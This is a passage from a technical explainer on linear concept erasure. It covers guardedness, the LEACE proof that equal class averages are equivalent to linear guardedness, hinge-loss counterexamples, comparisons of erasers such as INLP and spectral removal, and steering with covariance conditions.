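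The 2022 version has a related construction for regions cut out by hyperplanes through the origin. The weight vector for a region is the sum of the hyperplanes' normal vectors, each with a plus or minus sign depending on which side of that hyperplane the region is on. For the two coordinate axes, this gives the four weight vectors of the corner example.

The assumption is easy to meet when K is large. In a finite dataset where no value of X occurs with both values of Z, each distinct value of X can have its own region. In practice, it matters how few labels suffice and how many the task provides. A yes-or-no task provides two, while a language model predicting the next word chooses among tens of thousands. But if X and Z are independent, no function of X reveals anything about Z, however many labels there are.

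This affects how to interpret amnesic probing. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that if a language model's predictions change after erasure, this is evidence that the model used the concept. Unchanged predictions are weaker evidence that the model didn't use it than researchers had assumed, because the final softmax layer may have recovered the concept from what was left.

### Leakage from an adversary's labels

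The counterexample proves that a leaking classifier can exist, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked for one in real data. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of almost 400,000 short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. They encoded each biography with BERT and reduced the resulting representation to 256 numbers. They then chose 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and ran R-LACE separately for each pair to erase gender.

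This setup does not quite match the theorem. Ravfogel and colleagues had no eraser that guards against discretised models, so as an approximation they used one that guards against ordinary log-linear models. They then compared two kinds of task classifier on the erased representations.

The adversarial kind learns to leak. Training combines two logistic functions into a small network,

σ(β σ(α·x) + γ),

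where σ is the sigmoid, and adjusts both together to predict gender. Afterwards only the yes-or-no decision of the inner function remains, and a new log-linear model tries to predict gender from that decision. The ordinary kind is a logistic regression that learns to tell the two professions apart, with no access to gender labels.

With two labels, the adversarial decisions revealed some information about gender, but much less than the original representations did. The ordinary profession predictions revealed even less. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that R-LACE gives decent protection in practice but does not stop every linear adversary.

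They also left an odd result for later work. Logistic regressions trained directly on the erased representations ended up with a high loss, yet the small networks did better than chance, even though their decision boundaries are just as linear. The four corners suggest an explanation. When the class means are equal, the best logistic regression is a constant, but a network with a steep inner function can approximate a step function, which can be right more often than a constant.

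The protection failed with more labels. This test used a softmax classifier with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels as the inner model, again trained to help predict gender. For every pair of professions, at least one of these classifiers produced labels that revealed nearly all the information about gender, and 4 or 8 labels were enough for most pairs. Gender in BERT's erased representations therefore comes close to having the regions that the general theorem requires, with a very small K, so such regions are not limited to toy data.

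### Leakage from ordinary training

An adversary needs gender labels and control over what the classifier learns. The experiment with many labels shows what such an adversary can build, but not what a profession classifier would reveal about gender by accident. Two other studies of the biographies give some indication of this, because they trained ordinary classifiers to choose among all 28 professions.

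Both measured a gap in true positive rates. For each profession, this is the difference between the share of men and the share of women in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The root mean square over the professions gives a single number, which is zero if the classifier recognises men and women equally well in every profession. The results for BERT's representations, from *Null It Out* and *LEACE*, were:

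| Eraser | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.184 | 0.095 | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| LEACE | 0.198 | 0.084 | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 0.198 | 0.158 | 79.3% | 78.1% |

Erasure roughly halved the gap in the first two rows. The last row is more worrying because refitting the profession classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but brought back most of the gap. The refitted classifier's predictions still depended on gender among people with the same profession, even though its training did not reward distinguishing men from women.

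These gaps show that ordinary training can produce gendered predictions from erased representations, without an adversary. They are not comparable with the V-information in the adversarial experiments, because they do not measure how well someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted profession. The softmax may not be responsible for the gaps, since gender may remain linearly detectable within a profession even when it is guarded across all the biographies.

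A guarantee against one family of predictors is thus weak evidence of protection against another. Xu and colleagues found the same with neural networks on three datasets common in fairness research. When features were trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, that family generally could not recover it, but other families could. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, from October 2026, still cites possible indirect recovery as a reason to measure leakage in other ways after a representation has passed a linear test.

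## The 2023 proof that guardedness means equal class averages

*LEACE*, which Nora Belrose and colleagues released in June 2023, extends the 2022 definition of guardedness from cross-entropy to any class of losses. It proves that, for linear predictors and convex losses, a representation guards a concept exactly when every class has the same average representation.

### The general definition

The definition starts from a family V of predictors and a class of losses. V must contain every constant predictor, each value of Z must have positive probability, and X must have a finite average. Write E for the expected value and L(s, z) for the loss of the scores s when the true class is z. The lowest loss that the family can reach by reading X is

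inf E[L(η(X), Z)],

where the infimum, inf, runs over all predictors η in V.

X guards Z, with respect to V and the class of losses, if no other representation makes this lowest loss higher for any loss in the class. X is then among the worst inputs for predicting Z. The comparison covers every random vector X′ with a finite mean and the same number of components as X, including one that encodes each example's class and one that is always zero.

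Linear guardedness is the case where V contains the linear predictors b + Wx, with weight matrix W, and the losses are all those that are nonnegative and convex in the scores.

### Why the worst input makes a constant optimal

V includes the constant predictors, and this definition is equivalent to requiring that no predictor in V beats the best constant one. The proof compares X with the vector that is always zero. Let T be the trivially attainable loss.

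Suppose first that X guards Z. When the input is always zero, every predictor gives the same output for every example, so the lowest loss on that input is T. Because X guards Z, the lowest loss on X is at least as high. It is also at most T, because V contains the constant functions, so it equals T.

Now suppose that, for every loss in the class, no predictor in V has a lower loss on X than the best constant predictor, whose loss is T. The same constant predictor has loss T on any other representation X′, so the lowest loss on X′ is at most T. The lowest loss on X is exactly T. No representation therefore has a higher lowest loss than X, so X guards Z.

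This argument uses neither linearity nor convexity, so it also works if V is a family of neural networks. Guardedness then means that no network in the family predicts the concept better than a constant predictor.

It also connects the new definition to the old one. If cross-entropy is the only loss in the class, T is the V-entropy H<sub>V</sub>(Z), and the lowest loss on X is the conditional V-entropy H<sub>V</sub>(Z | X). Guardedness then means that these two entropies are equal, which is equivalent to ε-guardedness, as Ravfogel and colleagues define it, for every positive ε.

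### Equal averages are enough

Assume that every class has the same average representation, m. Take any linear predictor b + Wx and any convex loss. Its expected loss is an average over the classes:

E[L(b + WX, Z)] = Σ P(Z = z) · E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z].

Within one class the true label is fixed, so the loss is a convex function of the scores alone. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average score within class z is b + W E[X | Z = z], because the predictor is linear. Hence

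E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ Σ P(Z = z) · L(b + W E[X | Z = z], z).

The right-hand side is the loss the predictor would have if someone replaced each example by the average of its class. This step holds for any data, so spread within a class can never help a linear predictor under a convex loss. Since all the class averages are m, the right-hand side becomes

Σ P(Z = z) · L(b + Wm, z).

The scores b + Wm are the same for every example, so this is the loss of a constant predictor, which is at least T. The linear predictor's loss is therefore also at least T.

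In the four examples from the introduction, x is 1 and 5 for Z = 1 and 3 and 3 for Z = 0, so both class averages are 3. The predictor with score x − 3 gives the Z = 1 examples scores of −2 and 2, with cross-entropies of 2.127 and 0.127, which average 1.127. Replacing both examples with their average would give each a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693. Compared with that, the predictor's loss is 0.566 lower at 5 but 1.434 higher at 1. Its average loss over all four examples is 0.910, compared with 0.693 for the best constant predictor.

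The proof uses linearity only to move the average inside the predictor. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends it to polynomial predictors of degree N, which can also use products of up to N components of X. Guardedness then requires every such product to have the same average in each class. The four examples fail this test at degree two, since x² averages 13 when Z = 1 and 9 when Z = 0.

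### Equal averages are necessary

For the other direction, assume that no linear predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss. Cross-entropy is one of these losses, and the assumption for cross-entropy alone implies that the class averages are equal.

The proof starts from the best constant predictor, which has zero weights. If those weights are optimal, no small change to them can lower the expected loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight must be zero. *LEACE* proves this for a somewhat wider class of losses, then shows that cross-entropy belongs to it.

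At the best constant, let a be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class i when the true class is i, and let c be the derivative when the true class is anything else. The argument requires c to be nonzero and the same whichever other class is the true one. It also requires bounded derivatives, which, together with the finite average of X, justify differentiating inside the expected value.

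Changing the constant b<sub>i</sub> shifts the score by the same amount for every example. The derivative with respect to b<sub>i</sub> is therefore

P(Z = i) a + P(Z ≠ i) c = 0.

Changing the weights for class i shifts the score in proportion to X, which gives

P(Z = i) a E[X | Z = i] + P(Z ≠ i) c E[X | Z ≠ i] = 0.

From the equation for b<sub>i</sub>, P(Z = i) a equals −P(Z ≠ i) c. Substituting this into the equation for the weights leaves

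P(Z ≠ i) c (E[X | Z ≠ i] − E[X | Z = i]) = 0.

With at least two classes, P(Z ≠ i) is positive, and c is not zero. The average of X within class i therefore equals its average over all the other classes, and so its average over the whole population. This holds for every i, so all the class averages are the same.

It remains to check cross-entropy. Written in terms of the scores, it is

L(s, z) = −s<sub>z</sub> + log Σ exp(s<sub>j</sub>).

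The derivative with respect to s<sub>i</sub> is the softmax probability of class i, minus 1 if i is the true class. The best constant sets b<sub>j</sub> = log P(Z = j), so its softmax probabilities are the class frequencies. If p is the frequency of class i, the derivative is a = p − 1 when i is the true class and c = p otherwise. Both are bounded, c is the same whichever other class is the true one, and c is positive because every class has positive probability. The condition on b<sub>i</sub> also holds, since p(p − 1) + (1 − p)p = 0.

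For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the weights for class i simplifies to

p (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]).

Suppose that half of all words are nouns, 30% are verbs and 20% are adjectives, and that some component of X averages 1 for nouns and 0 for the rest. Its overall average is 0.5, and the derivatives at zero weights are:

| Class | Frequency | Average of the component | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
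| Noun | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Verb | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Adjective | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

A slightly positive weight for nouns, or a slightly negative one for verbs or adjectives, would lower the loss, so the best constant is not optimal here.

### What a small amount of V-information allows

Both halves of the theorem are about exact guardedness, but an audit usually finds a small positive V-information. For a concept with two classes, the derivative also bounds how far apart the class averages can be when the V-information is small.

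Let q be the frequency of Z = 1, let X be a single number with variance v, and let δ be the average of X when Z = 1 minus its average when Z = 0. Start from the best constant and add w(x − E[X]) to its score. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w, at w = 0, is −q(1 − q)δ. Its second derivative is never more than v/4, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The loss at w is therefore at most

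T − q(1 − q)δw + vw²/8.

Choosing the w that minimizes this expression gives

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Z) ≥ 2q²(1 − q)²δ²/v.

With equally common classes, the bound is δ²/(8v). The twelve examples used to illustrate V-information have class averages of 1/3 and −1/3 and a variance of 2/3, so the bound is 0.083 nats, close to the actual value of 0.087. These examples would meet a tolerance ε of 0.1 nats even though their class averages are 0.82 standard deviations apart. With ε = 0.001, the averages could differ by at most 0.09 standard deviations. The same bound applies to any weighted sum of the components of a longer representation.

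### An older result about logistic regression

In *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, Owen and Roediger (2014) had already proved that for logistic regression with two classes, the fitted weights are zero if and only if the two class averages are equal, although *LEACE* describes its equivalence as "previously unnoticed". Their theorem concerns finite datasets and assumes that no component of X is redundant and that the classes overlap enough for the best weights to be finite.

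Owen and Roediger were motivated by a problem unrelated to erasure. Some experiments estimate how the chance of an outcome rises with a dose, or how the chance of an explosion rises with the force applied. The fitted slope occasionally comes out negative by accident, even though the true slope can only be positive. Owen and Roediger showed that this happens exactly when the average dose is lower among the cases with the outcome than among those without it, regardless of unequal variances, skewed data or outliers. The result also holds for probit regression, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution, and for several similar models.

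Das, Das and Dutta (2026), in *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression*, use the same equivalence in the opposite direction. They test whether two or more populations have the same average by testing whether the weights are all zero in the logistic regression that predicts an example's population. Their proof does not assume that the true class probabilities follow a logistic model, and it allows the populations to differ in ways other than their averages. The method avoids estimating a full covariance matrix, which makes it practical for gene-expression data with more than 22,000 variables.

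The link between logistic regression and class averages was known before 2023. *LEACE* extended it by proving that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction under any other convex loss either.

### What "for all convex losses" does

If the class averages are equal, a constant predictor is optimal for every convex loss, as the definition of linear guardedness requires. The proof of the converse needs only cross-entropy. If no log-linear model can lower its cross-entropy by using X, the class averages must be equal, so no linear predictor can use X to lower its squared loss or hinge loss either. Zero V-information for log-linear models, the exact form of the 2022 condition, is therefore equivalent to linear guardedness.

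Squared loss could replace cross-entropy in this role. Its derivatives are unbounded, so the lemma in *LEACE* does not cover it as stated, but the corresponding result for ordinary least-squares regression is well known. *LEACE* also uses squared loss to extend guardedness to numerical concepts, such as age.

Some convex losses cannot replace cross-entropy. A trivial example is the loss that is always zero, which gives every predictor the same score. Hinge loss is a more important exception, because support vector machines use it.

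### A hinge-loss example

Suppose that 90% of examples have Z = 1. Half of these have x = 1 and half have x = −1. The remaining 10% all have Z = 0 and x = −0.5. The class averages are 0 and −0.5, so X does not linearly guard Z.

A constant score b between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of

0.9(1 − b) + 0.1(1 + b) = 1 − 0.8b.

This loss is lowest at b = 1, where it equals 0.2. Raising b above 1 only increases the loss on Z = 0, and lowering it below −1 gives a loss of at least 1.8. The trivially attainable loss is therefore 0.2.

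A linear predictor with score b + wx has an expected loss of

0.45 max(0, 1 − b − w) + 0.45 max(0, 1 − b + w) + 0.1 max(0, 1 + b − 0.5w).

The terms belong to the examples at 1, −1 and −0.5, in that order. To find a lower bound, note that max(0, t) is never below zero and never below t. So 0.45 max(0, t) is at least kt for any k between 0 and 0.45. Using k = 0.025 for the examples at 1 and k = 0.075 for those at −1, the expected loss is at least

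0.025(1 − b − w) + 0.075(1 − b + w) + 0.1(1 + b − 0.5w).

The coefficients of b (−0.025, −0.075 and 0.1) add up to zero, as do those of w (−0.025, 0.075 and −0.05), which leaves only 0.025 + 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.2. No choice of b and w can therefore bring the loss below 0.2, the loss of the constant prediction 1. A loss of exactly 0.2 requires both 1 − b − w and 1 − b + w to be zero, so b = 1 and w = 0 is the only optimum.

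Other losses do detect the difference:

| Loss | Best constant | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.312 |
| Squared loss | 0.0900 | 0.0878 |
| Hinge loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The argument from derivatives fails for hinge loss because the loss has no derivative at the corner where its flat part meets the slope, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls an "elbow". At the constant score 1, all the Z = 1 examples are at the elbow. Any nonzero weight raises the scores of some of them, which leaves their loss at zero, and lowers the scores of others, which increases their loss. With b = 1 and a small positive w, the examples at −1 add 0.45w to the expected loss, while the lower score of the Z = 0 examples at −0.5 reduces it by only 0.05w. Raising b by w would prevent the added loss at −1, but it would also raise the score of the Z = 0 examples by more than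 the weight had lowered it.

Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, worked out exactly when this happens. Let Z = 1 be the larger class. A support vector machine ends up with zero weights if and only if one can give each Z = 1 example a multiplier between 0 and 1 such that:

- the multipliers add up to the number of Z = 0 examples, and
- the sum of the Z = 1 examples, each times its multiplier, equals the sum of the Z = 0 examples.

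The penalty on large weights does not affect this condition. A dataset of 20 examples with the proportions above has nine at 1, nine at −1 and two at −0.5. Multipliers of 1/18 for the examples at 1 and 1/6 for those at −1 add up to 2, and the weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, as required. In effect, the condition for hinge loss is that some part of the larger class has the same size and average as the smaller class.

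When the classes are the same size, every multiplier has to be 1, and the condition reduces to equal averages. Hinge loss is then as good a test for equal averages as cross-entropy. The condition becomes easier to meet as one class gets rarer, because a smaller and more selective part of the larger class can match the rarer class's average. Rifkin and colleagues thought the requirements so strict that "one should never expect to encounter them in practice", but erased data always meet them because the class averages are equal. When a concept is rare, though, an auditor who trains a support vector machine and gets zero weights can't conclude that the averages are equal.

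Hinge loss can also make guarded data look unguarded. When the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant, but one can tie with it. In the four-example data with equal averages, the score x/4 − 0.85 has an expected hinge loss of 1, the same as the best constant, and its sign is right for three of the four examples. A support vector machine without a penalty on its weights could therefore choose this predictor, even though the data are linearly guarded. Such ties cannot occur under a strictly convex loss such as cross-entropy. As He and colleagues note, a linear probe that minimizes such a loss on the data used to fit the eraser gives every example the same score.

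### Which predictors succeed when the averages differ

If the class averages are not equal, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant predictor. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research organisation where Belrose worked on *LEACE*, shows that for concepts with two classes, such a predictor's weights can point only in certain directions.

Let δ be the average of X when Z = 1 minus its average when Z = 0, now a vector with one entry per component of X. Call a loss monotonic if raising the score never increases the loss when Z = 1 and never decreases it when Z = 0. Cross-entropy and hinge loss are monotonic. The theorem is that if a predictor with score β·x + α has lower expected loss than every constant predictor under some convex monotonic loss, then β·δ is positive, which means the angle between β and δ is less than 90 degrees.

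The proof supposes the opposite, that β·δ is zero or negative, and derives a contradiction:

1. The average score for Z = 1 is then no higher than the average score for Z = 0, and the overall average score lies between them or equals both.
2. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each example's score with the average for its class does not increase the expected loss.
3. Replacing both class averages with the overall average raises the score for Z = 1, or leaves it unchanged, and lowers the score for Z = 0, or leaves it unchanged. Since the loss is monotonic, this does not increase the expected loss either.
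4. Every example now has the same score, so the loss is that of a constant, which is at least T. The original predictor's loss was therefore at least T, and it did not beat every constant.

For instance, if δ = (2, 1), a predictor with weights (1, −1) may succeed because 2 − 1 = 1 is positive, but one with weights (−1, 1) cannot, whatever its constant, because −2 + 1 = −1 is negative. Squared loss is not monotonic, since it penalises a score above 1 even when Z = 1, but expanding the square leads to the same conclusion.

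If δ is zero, no weights have a positive inner product with it, so no predictor can beat the constant predictors. The theorem therefore proves one half of the equivalence, that equal class averages are enough for guardedness, for two classes and these losses. Owen and Roediger proved the same restriction on angles in 2014, but only for the weights of a fitted logistic regression or similar model. EleutherAI's version covers every predictor that beats the constant ones, however it was obtained.

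EleutherAI also stated a converse: if β·δ is positive, then some positive multiple of β, with a suitable constant, has a lower loss than every constant predictor. This holds for cross-entropy, because the loss starts to fall as soon as the weights move from zero in the direction β. But the post claims it for every convex monotonic loss, and the hinge-loss example contradicts that. In that example δ is 0.5, so β·δ is positive for any positive weight β, yet no positive weight brings the loss below 0.2, whatever the constant. The post's proof assumes that the loss has a nonzero derivative at the best constant, and this assumption fails at the hinge loss's elbow.

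The result matters for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's representations to change its behaviour. Adding a multiple of u to X changes a linear score by the same multiple of β·u, so researchers who don't know the model's weights β can't be sure whether a given u will raise or lower the score. Adding a positive multiple of δ, the difference in class averages, raises the score of every linear predictor that beats the constants. Under cross-entropy, no other direction has this property. If u is not a positive multiple of δ, there are weights β with β·δ positive and β·u negative, and a small enough positive multiple of these weights gives a predictor that beats the best constant but whose score falls when u is added.

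This explanation assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, and that its version of the concept matches the researcher's labels closely enough for its predictor to beat a constant on them. The labels can be noisy, such as "true" and "false" labels that include common misconceptions. The explanation doesn't predict how strongly the model will respond, since β·δ can be positive but tiny. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same theory for language and image models. It uses the difference in averages as the steering vector, and the 2023 equivalence to justify measuring linear information about a concept by its covariance with the representation.

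## Zero covariance and the transformations that achieve it

The class averages of the representation are equal exactly when its covariance with the concept is zero. With the condition in this form, we can find an eraser by solving a linear equation.

### The covariance identity

With one-hot labels, the component Z<sub>j</sub> is 1 for examples of class j and 0 for all others. Its covariance with a component X<sub>i</sub> of the representation is

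Cov(X<sub>i</sub>, Z<sub>j</sub>) = E[X<sub>i</sub>Z<sub>j</sub>] − E[X<sub>i</sub>] E[Z<sub>j</sub>].

The product X<sub>i</sub>Z<sub>j</sub> equals X<sub>i</sub> inside class j and zero outside it, so its average is P(Z = j) E[X<sub>i</sub> | Z = j]. The average of Z<sub>j</sub> is P(Z = j). Hence

Cov(X<sub>i</sub>, Z<sub>j</sub>) = P(Z = j) (E[X<sub>i</sub> | Z = j] − E[X<sub>i</sub>]).

Every class has positive probability, so this covariance is zero exactly when X<sub>i</sub> has the same average in class j as in the whole population. The cross-covariance matrix is therefore all zeros exactly when all the class averages are equal.

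In the earlier example with 50% nouns, 30% verbs and 20% adjectives, one component averages 1 for nouns, 0 for the rest and 0.5 overall. Its covariances with the noun, verb and adjective labels are 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. These are the negatives of the cross-entropy's derivatives at zero weights, and the formulas show that this relation always holds.

For a concept coded 0 or 1, the identity becomes Cov(X, Z) = q(1 − q)δ, where q is the frequency of Z = 1 and δ is the difference between the class averages. A difference of 1 gives a covariance of 0.25 when the classes are equally common, but only about 0.01 when q is 1%. The covariance can therefore be small for a rare concept even when the class averages are far apart.

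The three covariances in the example add up to zero because the components of a one-hot label always add up to 1, and X has zero covariance with a constant. Each column of the matrix is therefore minus the sum of the others, so with k classes the matrix has rank at most k − 1. This is why *LEACE* needed to remove only 17 directions for 18 part-of-speech tags. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the class averages differ, so it is below k − 1 if, for example, three of the averages lie on one line.

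### The test for an affine eraser

An affine eraser replaces x with Px + b, where P is a square matrix and b a list of constants. (P followed by brackets still means a probability.) Adding constants does not change a covariance, and the matrix factors out:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

So the erased representation linearly guards Z if and only if P times the cross-covariance matrix is zero. Equivalently, P must map every difference between two class averages to zero.

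This condition determines what P must remove, but not where it maps the rest. If X has d components and the cross-covariance has rank r, each row of P must be orthogonal to r independent directions, so P has d(d − r) free parameters. With 768 components and 18 classes, r is at most 17, which leaves at least 576,768 free parameters.

The valid matrices form a linear subspace, because if A and B both give zero when multiplied by the cross-covariance, so does any αA + βB. *LEACE* used this when its eraser made the representations at some layers of language models grow without limit. Mixing in an orthogonal projection, a second valid matrix that can never lengthen a vector, stopped the growth and kept the guarantee.

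Any affine map applied after the eraser also preserves guardedness, since multiplying a zero covariance by another matrix still gives zero. Erasing gender and then race therefore doesn't bring gender back, provided the second eraser is also affine. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that engineers can also merge an eraser into the weights of the linear layer that follows it, so that it adds no computation when the model runs. But if a linear map A is applied before the eraser, an eraser fitted to X may not work on AX, because its matrix would have to satisfy a different equation.

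Guarding gender and race separately does not guard their combination. Suppose a component of the representation is 1 for Black women and white men and −1 for white women and Black men, with all four groups equally common. It averages zero for each gender and each race, but its average differs between Black women and Black men. Guarding the combination requires a label with four classes.

### Four points and two erasers

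*LEACE* gives an example with two components and four equally likely points. It codes the concept as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, which doubles the covariances but does not affect whether they are zero.

| Original point | Z | Eraser A | Squared edit | Eraser B | Squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
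| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

The class averages are (0, 1) for Z = +1 and (0, −1) for Z = −1. The first component has zero covariance with Z, and the second has covariance (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. The matrix P must therefore map (0, 1) to zero, so its second column is zero and the erased point can depend only on x<sub>1</sub>.

Eraser A sets the second component to zero, and eraser B replaces it with a copy of the first. Both make the class averages equal. The mean squared edit is 2 for A and 1 for B.

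No affine eraser can do better than B here. Every valid matrix sends a point to (ax<sub>1</sub>, cx<sub>1</sub>) for some numbers a and c, before any constants are added. Since x<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + Z in these data, the mean squared edit is

(1 − a)² + (1 − c)² + 1,

and adding constants would only increase it. The minimum is at a = c = 1, which is eraser B.

Eraser A is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point on the horizontal axis. Such projections are the least disruptive choice when the line is fixed. Earlier work on linear erasure assumed they were the least disruptive in general, but the line can also be chosen. Eraser B moves the points to the diagonal, though not to the nearest points on it. Orthogonal projection onto the diagonal would move (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), but it fails the test because it maps (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5).

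### Which erasers pass

Mean projection, the simpler of the two methods in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projects orthogonally along the difference between the two class averages. This maps the difference to zero, so the projected data have zero covariance with the class label. For n classes, Haghighatkhah and colleagues use n − 1 projections, which works if each new direction is computed from the already projected data. With two classes, mean projection is also the same as the exact solution that Ravfogel and colleagues found for squared loss in their adversarial game, which removes the direction of the covariance.

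*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal. The method decomposes the cross-covariance matrix into orthogonal directions, orders them by how strongly they covary with the concept, and removes the first *k*, where the user chooses *k*. It achieves zero covariance if *k* equals the rank of the matrix, but not if *k* is smaller.

For gender in GloVe word embeddings, the rank should be one. But when Shao and colleagues removed one direction, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly. Removing two directions reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. A likely explanation is that the word vectors had a nonzero average. If the calculation does not subtract this average, the matrix can have rank two, and its leading direction may mostly reflect the average rather than the difference between the classes.

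Fair PCA compresses the data to fewer components while keeping as much variance as possible. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) required every linear function of the compressed data to be uncorrelated with group membership, and noted that this makes the group averages equal. They did not connect this condition to convex losses. To recover accuracy, they also offered the option of appending an ordinary compression of the data, shrunk by a factor λ. The guarantee fails for any λ above zero because a linear predictor can undo the shrinking by multiplying the appended numbers by 1/λ, although a penalty on large weights makes this harder.

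Iterative nullspace projection removes the direction of a classifier's weights instead of the direction of the covariance, so it is not designed to produce zero covariance. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show the difference with an example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. In their example, S and N are independent standard normal variables, Z depends only on the sign of S, and X = (S + N, N).

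A linear regression recovers S by subtracting the second component from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Projecting that direction out leaves a multiple of S + 2N, which still covaries with Z, so the iterative method needs a second round, which removes everything that is left. The covariance between X and Z, however, points along (1, 0), because N is unrelated to Z. Removing that one direction leaves only N, which is independent of the concept. If X had been (S, N), which carries the same information, the iterative method would also have stopped after one round. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

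The eraser in *LEACE* gives the edited X zero covariance with the concept. Among affine erasers that do this, it makes the smallest mean squared change to X, however one weights the components of X when measuring the change. If X already has zero covariance with the concept, the eraser leaves it unchanged.

### When the choice among valid erasers matters

Erasers A and B make edits of different sizes but keep the same information, because (x<sub>1</sub>, 0) and (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>) can each be computed from the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove the general version in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. If two projections destroy exactly the same directions, a linear classifier retrained after either one makes the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and training does not penalise large weights.

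The choice of eraser matters when nobody retrains the classifier. Suppose the task label W is x<sub>1</sub> and a frozen classifier uses x<sub>2</sub> as its score. Every score is zero after eraser A and equals W after eraser B.

Language models are usually frozen in this sense. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several models, using either its own eraser or full-rank spectral removal, both of which satisfy the covariance condition. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with the LEACE eraser and 3.24 with spectral removal, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. With spectral removal, the model predicted text less well than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. An experimenter who used only spectral removal would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. The two erasers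 also differ in their constants b, so the difference in their matrices may not explain the whole gap.

Holstege and colleagues instead use the remaining freedom to preserve the covariance with a task label, W. Their eraser, SPLICE, must satisfy a second equation, P Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W). Both equations can hold only if the directions to preserve do not overlap with those to destroy. In the four-point example, Cov(X, W) is (1, 1), which eraser B leaves unchanged and eraser A turns into (1, 0).

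Removing differences in averages can be useful for purposes other than hiding information. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used the *LEACE* eraser to remove language or source from document embeddings, because texts in the same language tended to cluster together regardless of subject. In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83 after erasure.

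### Steering with the same equation

MidSteer, which Gaintseva and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the zero in the covariance condition with other targets. To swap a concept with its opposite, an affine map f must satisfy

Cov(f(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z).

The smallest edit that does this for the four points swaps (1, 2) with (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with (−1, −2), so each class moves to the other's original positions.

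This symmetry is a problem when the change should go in only one direction. In tests on the image generator SDXL, a swap meant to turn horses into motorcycles also turned motorcycles into horses. The general form of MidSteer uses two labels, Z<sub>1</sub> for the source concept and Z<sub>2</sub> for the target, and requires Cov(f(X), Z<sub>1</sub>) = Cov(X, Z<sub>2</sub>). It changed horses about as well as the symmetric swap did, without changing motorcycles. On prompts for motorcycles, the score for matching "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7, while the symmetric swap lowered it to 53.3.

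### Continuous concepts

A concept can be a quantity, such as age, or a list of scores. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), for example, erases religion from online comments that have a separate score for each of six categories. The test for affine erasers still applies to such concepts, but zero covariance ensures linear guardedness only under squared loss.

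For squared loss, the proof is short. If Z has zero covariance with every component of X, the expected loss of a linear predictor b + w·X is

Var(Z) + Var(w·X) + (b + w·E[X] − E[Z])².

The first term is the loss of the best constant, and the other two are never negative.

The proof for other convex losses requires X to have the same average at every value of Z. Zero covariance guarantees this when Z is a one-hot label, because each class has its own covariance with X. A numerical Z has only one covariance with each component of X, and it can be zero even when the averages differ, because differences at some values of Z can cancel differences at others.

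For example, let X be a single number, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let Z = 5X³ − 3X. Anyone who knows X can calculate Z exactly. But E[X] = 0, so the covariance is 5E[X⁴] − 3E[X²] = 1 − 1 = 0. The predictor −0.5X does worse than the best constant under squared loss and better under absolute loss, which is the distance between prediction and truth and is also convex:

| Loss | Best constant, 0 | Predictor −0.5X |
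|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.571 | 0.655 |
| Absolute | 0.650 | 0.625 |

If Z were X² instead, X would still determine Z and have zero covariance with it, but no linear predictor could do better than a constant predictor under any convex loss. The values x and −x are equally likely, so X averages zero at every value of Z.

One remedy is to divide a quantity such as age into k bands and treat the bands as classes. Giving every band the same average representation then guards the band against every convex loss, but it doesn't guard differences within a band. The eraser may have to remove up to k − 1 directions.

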